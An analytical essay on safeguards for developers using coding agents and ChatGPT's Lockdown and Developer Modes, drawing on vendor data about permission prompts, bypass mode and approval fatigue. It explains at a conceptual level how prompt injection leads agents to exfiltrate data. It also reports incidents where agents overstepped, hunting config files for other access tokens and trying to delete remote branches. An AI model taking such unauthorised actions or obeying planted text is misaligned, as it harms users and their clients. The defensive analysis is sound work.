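# Power Users as the Least Protected Population in AI Deployments

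## Who power users are and what protects them

A power user of artificial intelligence is someone who works with a model in developer, research or agentic settings, usually with access to code, credentials or company systems. Most people use AI through a chat window and decide for themselves what to do with the answers. A power user more often runs an agent, which is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a browser, and acting on the results. The most familiar kind is the coding agent, which reads and writes code and runs commands. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Kiro. A tool-connected assistant, which is linked to outside services such as email, files or a company database, can put its user in much the same position.

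Settings and access make someone a power user, regardless of skill. An accountant who installs a coding agent to tidy up spreadsheets and turns off its approval requests is a power user, while a computer science professor who asks a chatbot about proofs is an ordinary user.

These people work in different circumstances. Independent developers use their own laptops and accounts, and nobody above them sets a policy. Technical staff at ordinary companies work on an employer's code, sometimes with access to live systems and customer data, and may have a security team behind them. Staff at AI laboratories have all of that, plus models that the public can't use yet. Internal deployment is the use of a model by staff of the company that built it, often before release. It brings insider risk, which is the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse that access, leak information through it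 or have it stolen. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier.

### How an agent works

In *Designing agentic loops*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

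The model itself only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, does the rest. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Anthropic walks through this case in its documentation, and it goes roughly like this:

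1. The harness sends the model the request, together with its standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model answers with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures.
3. The model asks to read the file and its tests, and the harness returns the contents.
4. The model asks for an edit and another test run. All three tests pass.
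5. The model answers in plain text, with no further tool request, and the loop ends.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. If the second test run had failed, the loop would have continued, and a larger job can take dozens of tool calls. Everything the tools return goes into the model's context, the text it works from, alongside the developer's request.

The operating system treats those tests as if the developer had run them, because the harness has the permissions of the developer who started it and passes them to the commands it launches. OpenAI's David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex by default "runs with the permissions of a real user". Anthropic similarly tells Claude Code users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

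That includes more than files. Developers' machines tend to hold saved passwords, access keys and open sessions with code hosts and cloud providers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers. Fixing a login test shouldn't require the key to a live customer database, but if the key is in that environment, a command can use it, and the request will look like a valid one from the developer. Giving agents their own identities, with narrower rights, would change this. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's.

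### The layers of protection

A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, whether in the model, the product or the computer it runs on. Coding agents have roughly six layers of safeguards, controlled by different people.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes harmful steps, and obedience to planted instructions, less likely | The company that builds the model |
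| Filters on input and output | Check what the agent reads and what it is about to do | The vendor builds them; users and administrators choose some settings |
| Permission prompts | Ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it | The user, within any limits an employer sets |
| Sandbox | Limits which files and networks the agent can reach | The user or employer on a local machine; mostly the vendor in a cloud session |
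| Limits on credentials | Keep keys away from the agent, or narrow what a key allows | The user or employer; partly the vendor in a cloud session |
| Logging | Records what the agent did | The user or employer; partly the vendor in a cloud session |

Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that scans tool results for planted instructions and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. In auto mode, a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions.

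A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits access to files and networks. If it has no holes, those limits hold however the model behaves, so a key that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it. People easily confuse sandboxes with permission settings. Anthropic explains that permissions determine whether Claude asks before it acts, while isolation determines what the action can reach once it runs. A user can therefore have many prompts and no sandbox, or a sandbox and few prompts. In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts, although a few exceptions remain, including any rules that forbid particular actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

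Default protections differ between products. Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can normally write only inside the current workspace and have no network access, and the agent must ask before going further. Claude Code starts recent interactive sessions in auto mode, but its sandbox stays off until someone enables it. Even then, Anthropic notes, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, run outside it with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

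Limits on credentials often depend on one person's diligence. When Willison wanted Claude Code to experiment with a hosting service, he created a separate organisation there, capped its budget at $5 and issued a key that worked only within it. Vendors set some limits themselves in the cloud. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex, for example, supplies secrets during setup and removes them before the agent begins work.

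Logging doesn't stop an action as it happens, but it helps people reconstruct events later. OpenAI's Codex exports its activity records only if the user or an administrator turns this on. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's machine and takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. The snapshots make a bad edit easy to reverse, but they cover only files, so a change to a remote database is not easy to reverse.

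An independent developer working locally is solely responsible for the bottom four rows of the table. Anthropic tells users in its security documentation, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." An employer can make many of those decisions for the individual, as OpenAI (2026) described doing for its own staff. Administrators there require Codex to stay inside its sandbox, and users can't override them. The agent needs approval to contact unfamiliar domains, login credentials are kept in the operating system's secure store, and an AI triage system analyzes the logs for the security team. So laboratory staff, who may have the most consequential access, can also work under stricter settings than a freelancer with the same tool.

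### What can go wrong

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it takes a harmful step beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. If the login test fails because a key has expired, an overeager agent looks for another key and uses it. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another entry, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a project's code), and it tried to delete the ones on the remote server.

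It may make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared database for a test copy.

It may fall to prompt injection: instructions hidden in content a model reads, meant to turn it against its user.

Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it.

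The developer whose database has vanished may not be able to tell which of these happened. Anthropic aims to block the action regardless of its cause, but it tuned its filter towards overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those. The list also omits the user, whom Anthropic's article on containment counts as a source of risk through carelessness as well as malice. For example, users ask an agent to get around a check that annoys them, or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

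### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Prompt injection works because a model receives the developer's request, the contents of a file and a stranger's comment on a web page as one stream of text, and can't reliably rank them by who wrote them. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this becomes dangerous when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant instructions in the content that make the agent collect private data and send it to an outside party, which security people call exfiltration.

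The combination can arise in a task as ordinary as fixing the failing test. The agent can already read private code and perhaps some keys. If the fault lies in a package that someone else maintains, the agent may read that package's documentation, which is untrusted content. It then needs network access to download a newer version. Codex blocks network access by default, so planted text could still spoil the fix but could not easily make the agent leak the keys. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, similarly approved of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode because it limits outbound requests.

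Vendors have usually fixed such holes in their own products quickly, by blocking the route data could leave by. They can't do that when users combine tools themselves, which Willison thinks MCP encourages by making it easy to mix tools from different sources. He also has little faith in filters, because catching 95% of attacks isn't good enough in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

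People disagree about whether that pessimism still holds. In August 2026, Anthropic published test results that led one of its staff to joke about having defeated the trifecta. Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation, and he described a kind of malicious package that he didn't see how auto mode could stop. This dispute is about data theft. An agent can also wipe the wrong database by mistake, without any attacker or untrusted content involved.

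### What "least protected" could mean

The phrase bundles together three claims that could each be true or false without the others:

- Fewer safeguards apply to power users than to people in an ordinary chat.
- More lies within reach when a safeguard fails.
- More harm results.

Testing whether fewer safeguards apply to power users requires checking which ones are on in practice and which people turn off. Vendors' terms are also evidence. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* marks optional features, such as network access for Codex, whose dangers the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI excludes these features from its standard representations and warranties and lets users decide whether to use them.

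An agent's reach depends on where it runs and what it can access. According to Anthropic, code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, with access to the filesystem, command line and network. Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, also runs on the user's computer, but it executes code inside a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared with it.

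Harm is the hardest to measure. A list of incidents can't establish which users are harmed most, because developers run many sessions and tend to write up serious failures, while harm to a chat user may leave no record. Harm can also reach people other than the user. When an agent deletes a company's data, the customers suffer along with the engineer who started the session.

Having few safeguards is separate from having much to lose. A hobbyist running bypass mode on an empty spare laptop has few safeguards and little to lose. A laboratory engineer may have every layer of protection in the table and still cause an outage with one bad command.

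A serious argument against calling power users the least protected is that developer tools come with sandboxes, file snapshots, rules that forbid particular commands, and modes that show a plan before anything happens, while an ordinary chat offers few of these. Users of developer tools also tend to know what they are doing. Anthropic argues that asking for approval is workable in Claude Code only because the average user is a developer, who can read shell commands and already installs software from untrusted sources several times a week. It gave Cowork a stronger boundary because it did not expect office workers to judge such commands. If that is right, the most exposed person is someone with a developer's access but without a developer's knowledge, and piling restrictions on experts would also be a failure.

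But knowledge helps only while the person is paying attention, and the same article reports that approval fatigue set in within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The two sides also disagree about whether permission prompts count as a protection. One side counts them as a protection that chat users lack, while the other sees them as work the vendor has shifted to the user and argues that a chatbot without access to files doesn't need to ask before deleting them.

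## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Developer Mode

ChatGPT has two optional settings called Lockdown Mode and Developer Mode. Lockdown Mode cuts many of the assistant's connections to the web and other services to reduce the ways private data can get out. Developer Mode adds connections, including tools that can change or delete records in other services. In June 2026, turning on either mode turned off the other, and Lockdown Mode did not affect network access in Codex. If fewer safeguards really do apply to power users, this is about the clearest example in a mainstream product. However, OpenAI has changed some of the details since June, and Codex's own defaults make the case less clear-cut.

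### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where administrators turn it on by assigning people to a role that includes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need the setting. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommending it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, a description that fits many developers.

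With the mode on, a personal user loses or partly loses these features:

- **Live browsing:** ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so search results may be old or missing.
- **Deep Research:** this feature searches many sources and writes a report, and it stops working altogether.
- **Agent Mode:** ChatGPT can no longer carry out tasks on websites by itself.
- **Live connectors:** ChatGPT can't query linked services, such as an email account, as it works.
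- **File downloads:** ChatGPT can't fetch files for analysis, although it still works with files the user uploads.
- **Web images and Canvas networking:** ChatGPT stops retrieving pictures from the web, and code written in Canvas, its workspace for documents and programs, can't reach the network.

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or the setting that controls whether OpenAI may train on the user's chats. A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat and leave it on everywhere else.

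### Why the injection survives

After planted text has manipulated the model, the attacker still needs a way to receive the data. Any live request can provide one, because it sends the server at least the requested address. Loading an image from a website is also a live request, which is probably why a security setting would cover images.

Lockdown Mode blocks planted text from sending data to an attacker, but it does not stop ChatGPT from reading or following that text. When ChatGPT opens a cached copy of a page, the request stays inside OpenAI's network and the attacker's server receives nothing. If an accountant uploads a supplier's invoice that contains hidden instructions, ChatGPT may still follow them and report the wrong total, but it can't use a live web request to send the accountant's other figures to the supplier. *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for the setting, acknowledges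 that an injection in an uploaded file or a cached page can still affect a response.

OpenAI describes the block as deterministic, meaning that ordinary software refuses the request every time and no model has to judge whether it looks suspicious. Willison thought this was the best thing about the design, since a devious enough text could trick a model acting as guard. But he also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect anyone against a determined data thief, because people who need strong protection have to turn on a special mode.

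The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* was less enthusiastic, calling the mode a band-aid because years of research have produced no fix for prompt injection itself. That's a fair comment on the research, but for someone mainly worried about a leaked client list, blocking the ways data can get out is most of what they need.

Lockdown Mode still leaves some ways for data to leak. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and write actions where they conflict with its protections. In employer-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and the administrator decides which apps and actions remain. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps for people in Lockdown Mode. It also warns against write actions whose results an attacker might see. For instance, a comment posted on a public bug tracker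 can carry data out just as a web request can. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data, but it brings in more data worth stealing.

### What Developer Mode adds

Developer Mode lets ChatGPT use any read or write tool that an MCP server offers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls it "powerful but dangerous" and reserves it for developers who know how to configure and test such tools safely. The guide warns about prompt injection, servers built to steal information, and model mistakes that destroy data.

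A model's mistake can damage data even when no attacker is involved. A developer might connect ChatGPT to a customer database through a server with a tool for updating records, then ask it to correct one phone number. If the model picks the wrong customer, or sends an empty field where the address should be, the database accepts the change as a valid request.

The main protection is that ChatGPT by default asks for confirmation before any write action, and the user can open the request to read exactly what it will send. As a precaution, ChatGPT treats every tool as one that writes unless the server marks it as read-only. But whoever built the server sets these marks, so they help much more against accidents than against dishonesty. Reading from a stranger's server also carries risk, because the question itself goes to the stranger.

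Users can also tell ChatGPT to remember an approval for the rest of a conversation. OpenAI advises doing this only with an application the user trusts to make further changes without asking. The approval prompts return in a new conversation.

Employees get some extra protection. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that only an administrator or owner can publish a server to a whole workspace, and that ChatGPT then works from a frozen copy of the tool list. If the server's developer later adds or changes a tool, the workspace doesn't get the update until an administrator has reviewed it. ChatGPT may also block some especially risky actions instead of asking for approval.

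It isn't clear who can use write tools now. The September 2026 version of the Developer Mode guide offered them to Plus and Pro subscribers as well as to businesses and schools. According to the help page on custom servers, which OpenAI updated in November, only Business, Enterprise and Edu customers get full access, while Pro users get read access.

### One mode or the other

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that enabling either Lockdown Mode or Developer Mode disabled the other. This is sensible, because a tool that writes to an outside service creates a route for data to leave, which is hard to combine with a mode meant to close such routes. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, and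 a developer building a tool that writes to outside services could hardly work under it.

Still, both modes were account settings, so a freelance developer who wanted to test one tool presumably had to give up Lockdown Mode in every other chat as well, including the ones about tax or a medical diagnosis. Employers had finer control, since their administrators could keep a person in Lockdown Mode while allowing a few trusted apps and choosing which actions each app could take.

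The rule may no longer hold. By 31 October 2026 it had disappeared from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, and it was still absent on 3 December. OpenAI also changed how people connect a server. In August, its *Quickstart* for plugin developers still instructed them to turn on Developer Mode first, but that step was gone by November. According to OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin*, the user enters the server's details, reviews a risk warning and selects "I understand and want to continue".

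These two changes are probably related. Once people could add servers without Developer Mode, a rule about Developer Mode no longer restricted much. OpenAI's current help page doesn't make clear whether both modes can now be on at once. The underlying conflict remains either way, because a personal account in Lockdown Mode still loses live access and write actions that clash with its protections.

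Users now see the warning once per server, when they are deciding whether to trust that server, which is an improvement. But the new arrangement is also easier to stumble into, because the old switch was in the security settings and had "developer" in its name, which kept some people out, and a plus button on the plugins page won't.

The exemption for Codex has not changed. In June, October and December, OpenAI's position was that Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. A developer might give Codex network access in the spring to install some packages, forget about it, and turn on Lockdown Mode in the summer after reading about prompt injection. Data in her chats would then be much harder to steal, but Codex, which can read her source code, would have the same network access as before. OpenAI discloses the exemption twice on the help page, but "lockdown" is a strong word for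 a setting that leaves out the product with the most access. To restrict Codex as well, she has to know that its network settings are somewhere else.

### Codex is strict until someone changes it

The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that Codex doesn't need Lockdown Mode because its sandbox is on and its network access is off by default. Its default web search also reads from an index of stored results that OpenAI maintains, much as ChatGPT's does in Lockdown Mode, which chat users have to find and turn on themselves.

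Chat defaults are looser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the standard plugin permission is "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT use connected data when relevant without asking each time. It still asks before a sensitive step, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the user's health records.

| | ChatGPT, ordinary settings | ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode on a personal account | Codex on the user's machine, default | Codex with full access |
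|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web pages** | Live | Stored copies | Stored search results | Live |
| **Other outbound requests** | Through whatever features and apps the user has connected | Mostly blocked | Only with approval | Open |
| **When it asks first** | Before sensitive actions | Before actions that remain available and need approval | Before using the network or leaving the workspace | Never |

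OpenAI also recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in folders without version control, where a bad edit would be hard to reverse. Even in folders where Codex may write, the sandbox by default keeps the project's version history and Codex's own configuration folder read-only, so a command can't quietly loosen its own rules by editing the settings there.

In the desktop app, the looser modes don't appear in the menu until the user enables them in the settings, according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"). These modes are full access and one in which a model reviews requests in the user's place. After enabling a mode, the user still has to select it.

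With default settings, a developer using Codex is better protected against data theft than someone using ChatGPT. I think this is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's products against the claim that power users are the least protected.

Many developers will eventually want to loosen this default, because real work requires network access for packages and documentation. If they simply switch on the network for sandboxed commands, those commands get unrestricted outbound access. Limiting them to approved sites requires a second feature, which is off by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the user can also approve running it again with full access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety documentation. Each of these steps has an ordinary reason, but after a few of them the developer has less protection than a chat user in Lockdown Mode and far more on the machine to lose.

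### The "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI marks some of these steps with an "Elevated Risk" label, which it introduced on the same day as Lockdown Mode. The label is a standard warning for what OpenAI called a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. For most of the labeled features, the danger is prompt injection.

Developers use several of the labelled features. The label covers network access in Codex and running Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. The desktop app's warnings about full access and automatic review both link to an explanation of elevated risks. In June 2026, the label also appeared at the top of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* guide.

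The settings screen for network access explains what will change, what risks may follow and when the access is appropriate. In the cloud version of Codex, the same screen also offers a safer option, which is to restrict the agent to particular sites.

In February, OpenAI promised to remove a label once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". On its later help page, OpenAI says only that it "may" remove one when it determines that the risks are reasonably mitigated. Neither version specifies a test, a success rate for attacks or an outside reviewer, so the company that sells the feature decides when the warning comes off. Codex's network access still had its label in September, so OpenAI has not rushed to remove it.

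### Does a warning make the choice informed?

OpenAI justifies offering these features by arguing that connected tools are useful and some people are comfortable with the risk, so people should be able to decide for themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same case when the cloud version of Codex got internet access in 2025. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that "people should read about the risks carefully and use when it makes sense".

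There are good reasons to leave this decision to developers. They know whether a laptop holds a hospital's patient records or a half-finished game, and OpenAI can't tell. A ban on network access would protect the hospital but only inconvenience the game's author. Developers also have a real choice, because the default is safe and they must deliberately turn on the risky setting.

A deliberate choice can still be badly informed. The label has only one level, so it covers both network access for a sandboxed agent and an agent with no sandbox that never asks permission, even though the risks are very different. The text beside full access is more informative, explaining that ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval. But on the command line, the option for running without a sandbox or approvals has a long name that includes the word "dangerously" and a short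 alias, "yolo", so people who type the alias don't see the warning.

Another problem is that the label covers a single feature, even though the danger comes from a combination, as in the lethal trifecta. If a developer turns on network access and puts a customer's key in the folder weeks later, no settings screen appears at that point. OpenAI lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the risks that remain in Lockdown Mode, and users can hardly consent in advance to a combination that the vendor hasn't foreseen.

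Users may not read Developer Mode's warnings. When the mode came out, Willison commented in a Hacker News thread, meetpateltech's *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, that it had plenty of warnings, "but we all know how much attention people pay to those". He was confident that most people experimenting with MCP didn't understand prompt injection, but this was an experienced observer's guess, and he offered no data. A study could test it by asking people who have just ticked "I understand" what could go wrong. There is better evidence on the separate question of whether they go on to read each permission prompt.

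The message has also varied. The Decoder noted that in June, OpenAI's questions and answers about Lockdown Mode described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk", though one that could grow. Someone considering the setting in early summer could have read both the warning label and this reassurance. By the end of October, the company was calling prompt injection "a known security risk".

OpenAI sometimes uses people's choices to set the default for everyone else. In September it changed the default for new health connections so that they no longer ask for permission each time, noting that more than 70% of users of the health feature had already chosen not to be asked. That figure doesn't show whether those people had thought about the choice or just wanted the prompts to go away. New users who leave their settings alone now get the majority's choice.

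The argument from choice is weakest when someone other than the person choosing bears the loss. A freelancer who turns on network access for a client's project accepts a risk on behalf of the client, who never sees the warning. Employers can make this decision for their staff, and *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI does so. A client whose freelancer works on a personal account has no such control and depends on how well the freelancer understood the warning.

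## What developers do with permission prompts

Developers approve nearly every permission prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in Claude Code, and by August it was reporting 97%. A permission prompt should be the developer's best chance to catch a mistake, because it appears just before the action and shows the command, whereas a warning on a settings screen appears only once.

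An approval rate of 97% alone can't show whether people take that chance, because it is consistent with both careful reading and pressing Enter without looking. Most requests are probably for routine work such as running tests, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, the interface that other companies build on, looked irreversible.

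Refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3% in about five months, which is also hard to interpret. Developers may have stopped paying attention, or Claude may have made fewer bad requests.

Users are much pickier about plans. In plan mode, Claude researches a task and proposes changes before editing anything, and users reject 39% of those proposals. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands. That's probably right, but rejecting a plan is milder than refusing a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option reads "No, keep planning", and a developer who likes everything except one file name would choose it.

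The command prompt also makes agreeing easy. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, for running a project's tests, has a short description, the command, and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. Two of the three ways to agree also reduce later prompts. A "no" without a comment usually stops the agent's turn, so the developer has to step in before work resumes.

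Even an attentive reader may learn little from the command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of permission designs, notes that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives less information than a plan or a preview of edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports, and automatic approval contributed to 80.

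### Turning the prompts off

Many developers turn the prompts off by running Claude Code in bypass mode, and a quarter of interactive sessions start that way. Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where Claude can't cause damage. The company hasn't reported how many sessions followed this advice, so the 25% may include many fairly safe ones. The figure also counts sessions rather than developers, so heavy users affect it more than occasional ones.

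According to a broader figure from Anthropic, 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This includes both people who once exempted a test command and people who never see a prompt.

Clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. Developers can also write such rules themselves, and 49.5% of active command-line users had done so for shell commands as of June 2026. A narrow rule might let Claude run only a code formatter without asking. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which are programs such as Python and Node that run code.

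It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of only those who wrote a rule, about a quarter of all users wrote a broad one.

Allowing all commands for an interpreter such as Python amounts to bypassing permission prompts, because Claude Code compares the rule with the text of the command. A broad Python rule matches any command that begins with "python", whatever the program does. If a developer exempts Python because they are tired of approving a data-cleaning script, Claude can also write a different program and run it without asking. That program can delete a folder, read a saved key or contact a server with the developer's permissions. A rule that forbids the usual deletion command may not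 help, because Anthropic warns that such rules don't match every form of the same operation.

A broad Python rule is also harder to notice than bypass mode. The status bar displays "bypass permissions on" when that mode is active, but it can still display "manual mode on" when the rule is in place. The developer still gets prompts for other commands, so she may reasonably believe she is reviewing everything important. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while running.

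The security company UpGuard (2026) found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left public on GitHub. According to SecurityBrief, one in five developers allowed unrestricted file deletion, and nearly 20% of the files let the agent save changes to the main code repository automatically. People who publish their personal settings may be less careful than most, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the files record what people permitted, which is better evidence than asking them.

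### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a coding study to measure whether people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

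The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Human blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Human approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

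In 110 cases, about one in ten, neither the tester nor auto mode stopped the command. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the commands that auto mode missed. They caught 6, so they mostly noticed the same dangers that auto mode did. A person as attentive as these testers adds very little as a second check, though someone who saw three prompts a day might add more.

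Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention as requests pile up, is the usual explanation, but it can't account for most of the failures. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six dangerous commands.

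Part of the fall might also reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly may get through more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the swap was random.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, which makes the 13.6% harder to interpret. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would do about as well. If the testers refused harmless prompts as rarely as ordinary Claude Code users, who turn down 3% of prompts, they were spotting some of the danger early on, but after 50 prompts a 5% block rate would be barely better than chance.

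The setting may have made people careless, since nobody was working on their own code and no real project could be harmed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved the command may have been making the same, fairly sensible, judgement. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, which would make the true rate at work even lower.

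Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It commissioned the study, sells auto mode, and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. If the company's own idea of a dangerous command shaped both auto mode and the test, the 89% figure would make auto mode look better than it is. The 800 to 6 split is too lopsided for these doubts to reverse the finding that auto mode reviewed commands better than the testers, but the size of the gap could be quite different on real projects. The study also compares auto mode with people who click through prompts in the ordinary way. Anthropic had conceded in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

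People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

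Their task was easier. They read descriptions in plain language, weren't writing code at the same time, and saw an unwanted action more than a third of the time, whereas a developer may go days without one. The unwanted actions also varied in seriousness. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is barely a security failure, while 22 refused to let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The two block rates therefore can't be used to rank developers against other people, but Yan's result suggests that human approval can work when the requests are few and readable.

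### Independent research on approval fatigue

Developers describe the fatigue themselves. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people don't like to admit this and may not have noticed it.

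One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that with prompts on, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Deadlines make review even less likely. A developer with three hours to deliver something described testing and shipping the generated work without reading any of it.

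These developers don't treat every request alike, though. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator access. Saving close reading for dangerous requests would be a good way to ration attention if developers noticed which requests were dangerous, but Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do that even with a clearly dangerous command.

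A larger survey found that developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

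One possible reason is that a developer can reread code after the agent writes it, run it and compare it with the old version, but to answer a permission prompt she has to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

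Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't explained just by heavy users hearing about more incidents and clicking through more prompts. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven action types.

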